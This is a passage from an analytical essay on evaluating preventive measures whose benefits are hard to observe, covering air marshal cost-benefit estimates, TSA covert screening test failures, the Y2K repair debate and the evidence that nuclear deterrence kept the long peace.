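The weak point is the 1.67% reduction, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. Hijackers don't know which flights carry marshals, so a few marshals might deter attacks on many flights. US regulators have generally aimed to spend no more than $10 million per life saved. By that standard, the marshals would have to save 90 lives a year, or 30% of the expected deaths. But counting only deaths understates the marshals' potential benefit. Mueller and Stewart elsewhere put the full loss from September 11 at $200 billion. One such attack every ten years gives an expected loss of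 $20 billion a year, and the marshals would justify their cost by preventing 4.5% of it. That is almost three times the assumed reduction, but deterrence could conceivably make up the difference.

Their later work, which models the whole sequence of defenses that a hijacker must get past, is less favorable to the marshals. Ohio State University's Mershon Center reports the result that marshals reduce risk by 0.2% and cost more than $1 billion a year. On those figures, they would pay for themselves only if the expected loss were above $500 billion a year, equivalent to two and a half September 11 attacks every year. In an article for Wired, the two estimated the benefit at less than 10 cents for each dollar spent.

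The two estimates of the reduction differ by a factor of eight, so neither deserves much trust. Comparing measures requires less precision. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller consider cutting the marshals' budget by 75%, to $300 million a year. TSA would double its $22 million program for arming pilots, and airlines would install a second barrier outside the cockpit for $13.5 million a year. The country would save about $865 million a year. Anyone who wants to keep all the marshals has to argue that the three quarters who would be cut do more good than the barriers and the extra armed pilots.

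### Covert tests at checkpoints

Checkpoint screening is easier to test than deterrence, because testers can try to get past it. Stewart and Mueller (2014), in *Cost-benefit analysis of airport security*, write the expected loss from one kind of attack as

expected loss = Pr(T) × Pr(L|T) × L

Here Pr(T) is the yearly probability that somebody attempts the attack, Pr(L|T) is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and L is the loss if it does. A covert test helps estimate Pr(L|T) but not Pr(T), so its result is between an output and an outcome. TSA's own risk model had a similar gap. A 2012 RAND review, which Stewart and Mueller cite, found that the model described only relative risks. It could help TSA rank two measures, but not decide whether either was worth its cost.

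In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried fake weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 tests, a failure rate of 96% (recounted in Inserra 2015, *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security*). If the tests were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 1% to 12%. A few months of testing indicated that these checkpoints would probably not have stopped a competent attacker who used the testers' methods, which even a century without attacks could not have shown.

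John Roth, then the department's inspector general, told Congress that the results were consistent at every airport. The tests examined the checkpoint as a whole, and Roth (2015) attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error. TSA had reason to expect these results, because its own covert tests had produced similar ones, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

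In 2017, the inspector general's office tested 20 airports of different sizes and again found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, but it classified the numbers (DHS OIG, 2017). IFSEC Global's *Failure rate of US airport security screenings is higher than 70%* (2017) reports a failure rate above 70%, while a source quoted by ABC News put it at around 80%, according to International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*.

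Detection therefore seems to have risen from about 4% to somewhere between 20% and 30%. The improvement may be dramatic, as IFSEC Global says, but the number of tests in 2017 is secret, and a change in the testers' methods could also have raised the rate. The public cannot follow TSA's own test results either, because GAO (2019) had to leave them out of the public version of its audit.

### Why a detection rate is not a rate of attacks prevented

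If nobody tries to carry a weapon onto an aircraft, a checkpoint that catches 95% of weapons stops exactly as many attacks as one that catches 5%. When people do try, some of those who get through will fail anyway, because the bomb is faulty or other passengers overpower them. And some potential attackers never come to the airport, because they expect screeners to catch them. Putting these together gives

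attacks prevented = (attackers deterred + attempts × detection rate) × share that would otherwise have succeeded

Suppose ten people would attack an aircraft if there were no checkpoint, and half of them would succeed. The checkpoint deters four and catches 25% of the other six. It prevents (4 + 1.5) × 0.5, or 2.75, successful attacks. Two of these are prevented by deterrence, which covert tests would not measure.

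Test results can still provide evidence about the threat. If the checkpoints of 2015 missed 95% of weapons, most attackers who tried to bring one through would have succeeded, so the lack of such attacks suggests that very few tried. The failures became public in June 2015 and no series of attacks followed, which counts against the explanation that many attackers had stayed away because they overestimated the checkpoints. Other defenses may have continued to deter them, however.

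TSA's defenders also point out that the checkpoint is only one of several layers of security, and adding layers does lower an attacker's odds. If an attacker has to get past three independent layers that each fail half the time, the chance of success is 12.5%. Stewart and Mueller, who are not apologists for the agency, wrote in Vox that in their model, a terrorist group has a one in 50 chance of bombing an aircraft and a one in 150 chance of hijacking it.

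This is a stronger defense of the security system as a whole than of the checkpoint. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who invented the term "security theater" to describe TSA, told Rahmanan that the most important improvements since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they must fight back. If those layers provide most of the protection, the checkpoint adds less. Roth also reported that some layers of security at the tested checkpoints were missing.

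Multiplying the layers' failure rates understates the risk if one weakness defeats several layers. An insider, for example, may not have to face the layers that a passenger does. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an inspector general's audit, which found that TSA had failed to enforce its own rules at about 20 airports and that some workers had kept active badges for months despite notices that should have disqualified them.

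### How a target for speed affected the searches

When an outcome is invisible, staff tend to work toward whatever their managers can see. Everyone in the terminal notices a long queue, but a missed weapon usually leaves no trace. A screener who takes time to check an alarm makes the queue longer and almost always finds nothing.

Peter Neffenger, who took charge of TSA in the summer of 2015, told Congress that November that too much emphasis on speed had contributed to the failed tests. He said screeners felt pressure to clear passengers quickly, at the risk of not properly resolving alarms. By June 2016, the complaints were about the queues. In *Frustrated Travelers*, his testimony to a Senate hearing on passenger screening, Roth (2016) reminded senators of the covert tests.

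Short queues have some security value, because a crowd waiting at a checkpoint is a target. Stewart and Mueller use a RAND estimate that more staff at Los Angeles airport could shorten the queues by 80% to 90%. But a bomber could go to the crowded arrivals hall instead, and they think the reduction in risk would then be close to zero.

TSA could reduce the distortion by giving managers a target for covert test results alongside the one for waiting times, so that hurried searches would show up as failures. Its public highlights for 2025 include waiting times but not covert test results. In CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* (2026), a former federal aviation agent argues that TSA still pays too little attention to security.

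### Secrecy and the audit recommendations

TSA withholds test results because details could help attackers. That is a strong reason to keep the testers' methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding an overall failure rate several years later, since nobody can learn from the rate how to get past a checkpoint. A high failure rate might encourage somebody to try, but public attention to it can also force an agency to improve. After 2015, the public could at least compare two rough figures.

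TSA has acted on some of the audits. The inspector general made one recommendation after the 2015 tests, and DHS OIG (2019) reported that TSA had taken corrective action and the recommendation was closed. The 2017 tests led to eight more recommendations, all classified. In 2019 GAO made nine recommendations about TSA's own covert tests and told Congress that TSA agreed with all of them.

However, closing a recommendation is an output. It shows that TSA changed a procedure or bought a machine, but only further testing can show whether screeners now miss fewer weapons. DHS has further to go with its border metrics, since six of the recommendations GAO made in 2019 and 2023 to improve them were still open when GAO reviewed the department's 2023 report.

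## The Y2K computer repairs: disaster averted or money wasted?

The Y2K repairs ought to be easier to evaluate than airport security, because there was no attacker to deter, everyone knew when the harm was due, and engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see what would happen. Organizations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the repairs, and January 1, 2000 passed with little trouble. People still disagree about whether the money prevented a disaster or was mostly wasted.

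### The fault and the repairs

Computer storage was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers kept only the last two digits of each year. Few of them imagined that their programs would still be running in 2000. Bowen (2015) gives the example of a program that works out the age of someone born in 1970 by subtracting one two-digit year from another:

- In 1995: 95 − 70 = 25
- In 2000: 00 − 70 = −70

In 2000, a program that stores only the last two digits of each year calculates the age of someone born in 1970 as 00 − 70, which gives −70 instead of 30. The program may then stop with an error or carry on with the wrong age. Programs use similar calculations to check whether a credit card has expired or to calculate how much interest a customer owes.

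Martyn Thomas led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K services for several years in the 1990s. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Thomas (2017) describes how organizations did the work. They listed all their systems, found the ones that handled dates wrongly, and repaired or replaced them. The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits, but this meant changing the programs, the stored data and any systems that exchanged dates with them.

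A cheaper method, called windowing, left the data unchanged and added a rule for guessing the century. For example, a program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It would then calculate 2000 − 1970 = 30. But it would read a birth year of 1915 as 2015, and it would misread the current year from 2020 onward. Some organizations set their clocks back and put off the repair.

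### Where the $300 billion comes from

The usual figure for the worldwide cost is about $300 billion. The Conversation gives no source for it, and Thomas, who gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion, warns that it is not well supported. It probably comes from the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC), whose estimate of $320 billion appears in a footnote to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The committee collected several estimates for the report.

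| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | United States | About $100 billion |
| IDC | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner, a technology research firm | United States | $150 billion to $225 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

Estimates of what the Y2K repairs cost vary widely, partly because there was no agreed way to calculate them. Many organizations counted their lines of code and assumed a cost of one dollar per line. Some of the money went on new equipment that organizations would have bought a few years later anyway, so the extra cost of Y2K was smaller than the total spent.

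### What failed

The Senate committee knew of hundreds of computer problems around the turn of the year, none of which caused serious disruption. Medicare payments worth $50 million arrived a day late. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. Hospitals in several countries had trouble with dialysis machines, and a South Korean court summoned people to appear in 1900. The committee took these cases from news services and other sources it considered reliable, but it could not verify each one or be sure that Y2K was the cause.

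Thomas's list includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. This probably overstates what happened. The committee mentions only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven American plants and problems with non-critical computers at two in Spain, although it also reports that a fault at a Ukrainian plant cut power generation by 45%.

In the most harmful failure that Thomas describes, a computer system used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women in January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some whose pregnancies were at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

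Some repairs caused failures of their own. A faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In Milwaukee, the telephone company had to reprint the government pages of its directory because software it had updated for Y2K had filled them with errors.

Nobody knows how many failures there were, because organizations had no reason to report a problem they could quietly fix. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Australia, reported no incidents on an official international website, while news services were reporting many in those countries.

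### The countries that did little

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. His main evidence is an unplanned comparison between English-speaking countries, which made enormous efforts, and others, which did much less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British task force advised travelers to stay away from Italy and Germany around the new year. Yet Italy came through about as well as Britain, and so did small firms and schools that had done nothing.

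Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, noticed the contrast beforehand. He found that British companies such as BT and Unilever were each spending at least £100 million, while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing about similar equipment. Anderson (1999) concluded in *The Millennium Bug* that the two groups could not both be right. Russia also did little and had no disaster.

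Quiggin had very little data to test the argument. He worked from short official reports, government announcements and press coverage. He had no count of repairs or failures by country, and he cites no survey of the small firms and schools that reopened without problems. He had also predicted in print in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble, so he had a reputation to defend, as did Thomas and others who had worked on the repairs.

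The figures for spending are better, though rough. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations backing and World Bank money, divided IDC's estimates of each country's 1999 spending by its number of telephone lines, because nobody had a reliable count of computers. Thomas quotes the results for three countries, and the last column of the table below gives examples from the Senate committee's list.

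| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line | Some reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 | Late Medicare payments; a fault in a spy satellite system |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 | Court computers failed in Naples and Venice; a court in Bari lost its data for 1999 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 | A laboratory analyzer and a temperature monitor at an aluminum plant shut down |

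Italy therefore did spend money on repairs, about half as much per telephone line as the United States in 1999. The gap over the whole period was probably wider, because American organizations had started years earlier. IDC's total of $134 billion for the United States comes to about $780 per line. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, its total per line was about an eighth of that.

The comparison suggests that a country could spend far less than the United States and still avoid serious disruption. It cannot show what would have happened with no repairs, because Italy made some.

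### Whether other people's repairs protected them

The natural experiment is also valid only if repairs in one country did not help others. The Conversation argues that they did, because software companies sent their patches worldwide. Unlike displacement, which makes a program look better than it was, this effect, called a spillover, makes it look worse, because the comparison group gets some of the benefit without paying.

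The Senate committee's list contains some evidence for this. Merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged customers more than once for the same purchase. A small trucking firm in Portland skipped an upgrade to its accounting program and could not access its accounts. These cases show that ready-made patches existed and that firms that ignored them could suffer, though not very badly.

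Quiggin objects that if safety had depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, as officials had claimed, Italy could not have relied on repairs made abroad. Quiggin also argues that if relying on them worked, Australia should have done the same. The first objection is good against campaigns that had offices checking their microwave ovens, but it does not apply to a commercial program that the manufacturer could repair once for thousands of customers. The second works for any one country but not for all of them, since somebody had to pay for the first repairs.

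However, patches could not fix programs that a bank or ministry had written for itself. Spillovers therefore explain why small firms escaped trouble better than they explain why large Italian organizations did. Robin Guenier, in *Y2K aftermath*, says that big companies in Italy and Spain did not ignore the problem, even though their governments publicized it less. Guenier directed Taskforce 2000, which campaigned for repairs in Britain, and he gives no figures, but IDC's estimate of Italian spending is consistent with his claim.

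### Old systems, late repairs and hidden failures

Another reply is that countries that prepared less had less at risk. In Newsday, the historian Zachary Loeb writes that many countries turned out to rely less on computers than the United States did. This is convincing for poor countries with few computers, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that the danger was supposed to come from old mainframes and code from the 1970s and 1980s, so less advanced countries should have suffered most. But a country that bought its computers late may have had few old programs to worry about. Neither side has figures on the age of each country's software, which would be needed to decide between these views.

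The Senate committee thought that outsiders might have underestimated how much work other countries did in the last two months of 1999. Automated tools had also cut the cost of fixing a line of business code from $1–$2 in 1996 to a few cents by the end, according to the Cooperation Center. At three cents a line, repairing a 300,000-line program would have cost about $9,000, down from at least $300,000. A country that started late could have repaired as much code as the United States for a small fraction of the money, so low spending is weak evidence that it repaired little.

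This weakens Quiggin's natural experiment, but it also strengthens the case for waiting, at least for organizations that could tolerate the risk. It does not show that everyone could have waited, because the early starters paid to develop the tools.

It is unclear how many small firms were unprepared. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) put the readiness rate of small and medium-sized British businesses at 86%. Four months earlier, Anderson had written that the average small business owner was doing absolutely nothing. Both could be right, since a firm with one new computer might be ready without having done any work. If so, the readiness rate does not measure how much the government's campaign achieved.

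Failures might have been easier to hide than repairs. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. People may have kept quiet about faulty invoices, but no country could have hidden a long power cut or the collapse of its banks. And Quiggin would have expected failures that an organization could fix before anyone noticed.

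### What the tests found

The most direct evidence that the repairs were needed comes from tests on unrepaired systems. When Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants to December 31, 1999, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. In a similar test at a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers shut down the reactor because they could not recognize the new date. The British defense ministry found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing.

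Quiggin (2005), in *Mini Y2K on the way*, argues that there is no reason to believe such stories, which he calls anecdotes, because countries that did almost nothing were unaffected. This goes too far, because some of the stories come from the organizations that ran the tests, and the lack of failures in Italy doesn't show whether the software in a British missile was faulty.

People tend to repeat the most alarming test results, so stories about Y2K faults cannot show how common serious faults were. A test at the food company Kraft is more useful because it also counted the systems that passed. Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control its machinery. About 83 of them used dates, and 4% of those had a fault, which is about three controllers, or 0.4% of all those tested. Even so, Kraft considered every faulty controller critical, because it would have to stop a production line if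 it could not be sure that the food was properly cooked.

Faults were more common in the British defense ministry, which identified over 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical. It reported that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work.

A clock test, like a covert test at an airport, shows whether something fails but not how much harm would follow. The Cooperation Center conceded that when people spoke of Y2K "failures" in power and telephone equipment, they often meant that managers would get incorrect information, not that service would stop.

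### A survey of one university

Anderson tried to find out how much harm the faults would have done. Cambridge University has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, whose work ranges from treating patients to running particle accelerators. In 1998 the university told them to list their systems and either test each one or ask its supplier. Most of the systems were fine. Many of the faulty ones were personal computers that only needed their date reset after the new year. Others would print a wrong date that did not matter to their users. The university had to replace a few systems, including some laboratory instruments and burglar alarms.

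Anderson concluded in December 1999 that none of the faults would have seriously affected the university's work if everyone had ignored them until January. If an electronic lock failed, for instance, somebody could replace it with an ordinary one in half an hour. The university's search had therefore achieved very little.

This conclusion leaves out the suppliers' work. Major equipment such as the university's magnetic resonance scanners would have failed without patches, which the manufacturers had already supplied. Anderson's survey is good evidence that most customers did not need to look for faults themselves, but it is not evidence that manufacturers could have left their products alone. A university can also send its students home if the power fails, as Anderson pointed out, but a hospital cannot send its patients home.

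The survey covered only one organization and was done before the date change. A better test would compare how similar organizations fared afterward with and without preparation. The UK government came close to such a comparison when it reported that several countries had ignored the advice of its weather service, the Met Office, and then suffered failures. But it did not say how many countries ignored the advice without harm, or how many followed it and still had failures.

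### Was the fault real?

The dispute mixes three separate questions. The easiest is whether the Y2K fault was real. It was, and people who call it a hoax are wrong. The tests found the fault in many kinds of equipment, and it caused failures in January 2000. Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems and that some critical systems needed fixing.

### Was mass failure likely?

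The research firm Forrester predicted that Y2K would cause serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT. Many people worried most about embedded systems, the small computers inside other equipment, because nobody knew which of them used dates. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. After more testing, the forecast fell to 0.001% in the last months of 1999. By one estimate, the world had about 7 billion embedded systems, so the expected number of failures had fallen from at least 140 million to about 70,000.

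Quiggin also notes that in 1999 many organizations were already processing dates in 2000, for example in their accounts for the coming financial year. Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999, which implies nearly twice as many afterward. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system, Quiggin's best estimate of such failures in 2000 was also zero.

Seeing no failures does not prove there was no risk, but the formula behind the rule of three can set an upper limit on it. If nobody saw a critical failure in 1999, the expected number was probably no more than three for that year and no more than about six afterward. This estimate assumes that Gartner's forecast was right and that reporting was complete. It also leaves out the extra failures that Gartner expected in embedded systems when the date changed, though by then the chip tests had made those look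 unlikely too. So by late 1999 there was good reason to think that mass failure would not happen.

But that was after years of repairs. Nobody knows what would have happened if every organization had left its programs alone from 1995 on, because no country with many computers tried it. The Cooperation Center believed that many financial systems would have stopped working entirely. Given how many faults programmers found, trouble with payrolls, bills and benefits would probably have been widespread. The evidence that power and water supplies would have collapsed is much weaker.

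### Was it right to repair everything beforehand?

The alternative that Quiggin favors is to "fix on failure", that is, to leave a system alone until something goes wrong and then repair it. The choice can be written as a break-even calculation. Let R be the cost of checking and repairing a system in advance, D the full cost if it fails, including the later repair, and p the chance that it fails if left alone. Repairing in advance is cheaper on average if

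R < p × D, or equivalently p > R/D

The Inland Revenue, Britain's tax office at the time, spent £30 million on its repairs. The UK government estimated that dealing with a failure of the tax office's main systems could have cost up to ten times as much. The repairs were worthwhile if the chance of failure without them was above 10% for a failure costing £300 million, or above 20% for one costing half that. For old systems full of dates, a chance above either threshold seems plausible. For the electronic locks at Cambridge, a failure would have cost so little that hardly any advance work could have paid for itself.

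The Australian Treasury gave another reason for calm before the event. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes the department's advice that firms knew exactly when the trouble would come and had time to plan how to keep production going until they could fix it. Many organizations kept extra staff on duty on the night of the date change, which let them fix faults quickly.

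Fixing on failure works badly when a failure is hard to notice, as with the tests for Down's syndrome, where the system went on producing results that looked normal. It also works badly when too much fails at once. A firm can do its invoices by hand for a week if the telephones work and it can find a programmer, but D rises for everyone if thousands of other firms need the same programmers. Leaving minor systems until they failed was safe partly because other people had repaired the major ones.

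This suggests repairing critical systems first and most others only when they fail, and people on both sides have come close to saying so. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, Quiggin favors fixing systems when they fail, except for critical systems that depend on exact timing. The Cooperation Center, which defends the whole effort, says that dealing with critical infrastructure first and lesser problems later "worked splendidly". Guenier concedes that companies may have spent too much.

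Guenier still thinks the spending was right given what people knew, and compares it to fire insurance on a house that never burned down. The Senate committee also called the expense necessary, based on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999. Judging a decision by what people knew when they made it is fair, but the insurance argument, like the defense of the NSA's telephone records, needs an estimate of the risk, and the estimates changed a great deal during 1999.

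Guenier also says that no major organization scaled down its project as it learned more. Quiggin's account of the incentives makes this less reassuring. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if all went well and might face a lawsuit if anything broke. A manager who recommended repairing everything ran almost no risk, because he or she could cite the preparedness paradox and credit the repairs for a quiet new year, even if they had made no difference. Managers would therefore have had reason to keep spending whether or not the danger was shrinking.

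Even so, acting on the evidence of 1999 could not have saved most of the money, because only about a quarter of the US total was spent that year, if IDC's two American figures are comparable. Quiggin is probably right that organizations spent too much on minor systems, but to show that *most* of the money was wasted, he would need to know how much of it went to those systems, and nobody has published that figure.

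### The records that would have settled it

Australia's official account of its program was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. A useful evaluation would have needed a record for each system: how important it was, whether it had a date fault, what the fault would have done, what the repair cost and when it was made. After January 1, organizations would have added any failures, how long each took to fix and what it cost. To get honest answers, governments could have promised to keep the records confidential. Congress had already limited the legal liability of companies that shared information about their readiness in good faith.

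Computers also allow a test that is impossible for a flood barrier or a border. An organization can keep an unrepaired copy of a program on a separate machine, feed it the same data as the repaired one, and watch what happens after the date changes. Comparing the two directly measures the effect of the repair, at least within that program.

A large organization could have chosen some minor systems at random and left them unrepaired. If it had left 1,000 alone and none had failed seriously, the upper limit on the rate of serious failure would have been 0.3% by the rule of three. Managers could have compared that rate with the cost of checking each system.

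### The 2038 fault

A similar date problem in 2038 will provide another chance to collect this evidence. Many systems based on Unix, a widely used family of operating systems, store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Older versions hold that number in 32 binary digits, one of which shows whether it is positive or negative. The largest number they can hold is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647, which the count will reach on January 19, 2038. One second later, the count will jump to a large negative number, which a program would read as a date in December 1901.

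The usual repair is to store the time in 64 bits, which is enough for about 290 billion years. In 2000 the Senate committee did not expect 2038 to cause widespread problems, because there would be so much warning. According to The Conversation, most of the affected systems should be gone by then, though critical ones can last a very long time. A programmer who commented on Quiggin's retrospective was already converting the embedded systems he worked on.

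None of them mentions anyone keeping unrepaired copies for comparison, or recording what each repair cost and prevented. Organizations making 2038 repairs now could start doing this with little extra effort, since they have to find and test the affected systems anyway. If they keep no such records and few systems fail in January 2038, people could argue again about whether the repairs averted a disaster or wasted money.

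## Nuclear deterrence: decades without nuclear war as evidence

It is hard to test the claim that the threat of nuclear retaliation has prevented both nuclear war and conventional war between great powers since 1945, because there is no world without nuclear weapons to compare with ours. According to the theory behind the claim, as Avey (2023) describes it, two states with nuclear weapons cannot achieve military victory over each other, so they have less reason to compete or fight.

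The claims that deterrence prevented another world war and that it prevented nuclear war need different counterfactuals. Judging the first requires imagining the years since 1945 without nuclear weapons, but nuclear war would also have been impossible without them. Unlike a levee or a metal detector, deterrence creates one of the dangers it is supposed to control.

### What 81 years without nuclear use can rule out

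The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/81, or about 3.7%, for the yearly chance of nuclear use after 81 years without it. This limit is weak, because a 3.7% yearly chance would still mean about a 98% probability of at least one use in the next century.

The record also does little to distinguish between lower estimates of the risk. The probability of 81 years without nuclear war is 44% if the yearly chance is 1%, and 92% if it is 0.1%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 2.1 in favor of the lower risk. These figures cover only the risk with deterrence in place and don't show how much higher or lower it would have been without deterrence.

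The rule assumes that the yearly chance of nuclear war stayed the same, which is hard to believe. In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Francis Gavin (2020) notes that eight more states have built nuclear weapons since 1945. He thinks the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. By the mid-1960s each superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a surprise attack, which reduced the temptation to strike first.

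If the annual chance of nuclear war varies, a record without one limits only the total risk over the whole period. Suppose the chance was 2% a year until August 2021 and has been 20% a year since. The probability of 81 years without nuclear war would still be about 7%, so the usual test would not reject this history. The record is therefore a particularly poor guide to the current risk.

### Histories that nobody is left to study

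A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to see that deterrence had failed. Judging the risk of such a war only from the cases where people survived is therefore survivorship bias.

Suppose that every nuclear war would end human life. If the chance of war were 1% a year, 44 of 100 worlds would still have historians after 81 years, compared with 92 of 100 at 0.1%. If survival itself counts as evidence, it favors the lower risk by 2.1 to 1. But someone who takes the existence of historians for granted would learn nothing from it, because all historians see the same record of no nuclear war. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is correct.

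Whether to take the existence of historians for granted matters less for most kinds of nuclear use, because they leave witnesses, as the bombings of 1945 did and a single strike or a regional war would. If half of all nuclear wars would leave no historians, taking their existence for granted raises the upper limit on the yearly chance of nuclear war from 3.7% to about 7.4%. False alarms and other near-accidents do leave survivors, so studying them can reveal dangers that are not apparent from decades without nuclear war.

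### Other reasons for the long peace

In 1986, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the years without a war between great powers "the long peace". He attributed it partly to nuclear weapons. E-International Relations quotes the argument that these weapons made it hard for American and Soviet leaders to feel the optimism that usually comes before a war. Leaders may start a war if they expect a quick and easy victory, but few can expect one against an opponent with thousands of warheads.

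John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), argued that the peace would probably have held without them. This is the political scientist who later applied break-even analysis to homeland security. Mueller gave four reasons:

- World War II had killed some 50 million people, and nobody who remembered it wanted another.
- The United States and the Soviet Union had won that war and were fairly content with the result.
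- Soviet doctrine favored subversion and revolution over a direct attack on a major power.
- Both sides believed that a small conflict could easily grow into an intolerable one.

Mueller also thought American industry would have deterred Stalin. During World War II, the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and 1,966 locomotives. He argued that even if Soviet troops had overrun Western Europe, they could not have stopped the Americans from mobilizing and wearing them down as they had worn down Japan.

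Mueller answered the objection that nuclear war would be far worse than a repeat of World War II by saying that jumping from the 50th floor is more frightening than jumping from the 5th, but hardly anyone who is content with life will do either. This is persuasive about leaders who expect a ruinous war, but Mueller's own history shows that leaders in 1914 and 1939 started wars because they thought they could avoid a long and ruinous one. As Gaddis argues, nuclear weapons make that mistake harder to make. Mueller conceded that the weapons might help if a reckless leader like Hitler came to power, and called them "extra insurance against unlikely calamity". The value of that insurance, like the value of the NSA's telephone records, depends on how likely the calamity is. Mueller also admitted that nobody can conclusively refute the nuclear explanation, because nobody can rerun the events.

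Nina Tannenwald offers a rival explanation for the absence of nuclear use. She argues that a taboo has made use unthinkable, even against enemies who could not retaliate. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, discusses the idea in *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (2015), an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, and doubts that a taboo would hold in a desperate war. World War II began with restraints on bombing civilians and ended with the burning of whole cities.

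### Was the peace unusual?

Gaddis and Mueller both try to explain a change after 1945. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examines whether there was a change, using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Clauset calls a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it in the top quarter of these wars.

| Period | Large wars begun | Average interval |
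|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the first period) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset simulated thousands of alternative histories in which the odds of a war being large never changed. Each history kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but assigned each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so a long peace is ordinary even if the causes of war stay the same. The pattern after 1940 would have to continue for about another century before it became statistically distinguishable from luck.

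The 62% figure somewhat understates the evidence for a change because it includes quiet stretches anywhere in the 181 years. People who credit nuclear weapons have a reason, independent of the war counts, to look specifically at the years after 1945. If the 24 large wars had started at random times across the period, the chance of five or fewer starting in the last 64 years would be about 10%. That is more suggestive than 62%, but it still doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

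Clauset's test also covers wars between any states, but nuclear deterrence is supposed to restrain mainly states that face nuclear weapons. Clauset notes that peace in Europe may have coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. A worldwide count could therefore miss a real change among the great powers.

The results of studies limited to the great powers depend heavily on what they count. In one calculation, the political scientist Jack Levy put the chance of 44 years without a great-power war at 0.005, based on the previous five centuries. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, instead counted peace between pairs of major powers. They found 881 overlapping periods of 42 peaceful years within 2,660 years of peace between pairs, and concluded that the chance of such a period was about one third.

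The two figures measure different things. A particular pair of countries can easily avoid war for 42 years, but it is much harder for every pair to do so at once. Siverson and Ward make a better comparison, with the years from 1871 to 1913. The earlier period averaged 19.9 pairs of major powers, compared with 11.8 after 1947, so there were more opportunities for war. Each period had one war that might count as an exception to the peace: the Russo-Japanese War in the earlier one and the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, in the later one. The earlier peace, which ended with World War I, was arguably more remarkable, and it came about without nuclear weapons.

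### Counting crises instead of wars

Great-power wars are too rare to compare, so researchers studied crises instead. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 cases in which one state threatened another and a third state threatened to use force to protect the target. In 34 of them, or 59%, the threatening state held back. The cases included colonial rivalries and the approach to both world wars, so the study tested military threats in general more than nuclear ones.

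In *Deterrence* (1990), Lebow and Stein challenged Huth and Russett's data. They accepted the same definition of deterrence, but thought only ten of the cases met it and at most two of those were successes. The only robust success they found was an American warning that stopped Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964. Huth and Russett replied that the United States had threatened to suspend aid to Turkey, not to fight.

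The disagreement was about how to establish what a government intended. Huth and Russett relied on visible behavior, such as public threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein objected that governments move troops for many reasons, and wanted documents showing that the attacker meant to attack and the defender meant to resist. Researchers who rely on visible behavior can mistake a bluff for a deterred attack. If they instead judge intentions from documents without fixed rules, their knowledge of the outcome can influence the judgment.

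### Why the strongest threats can have the worst record

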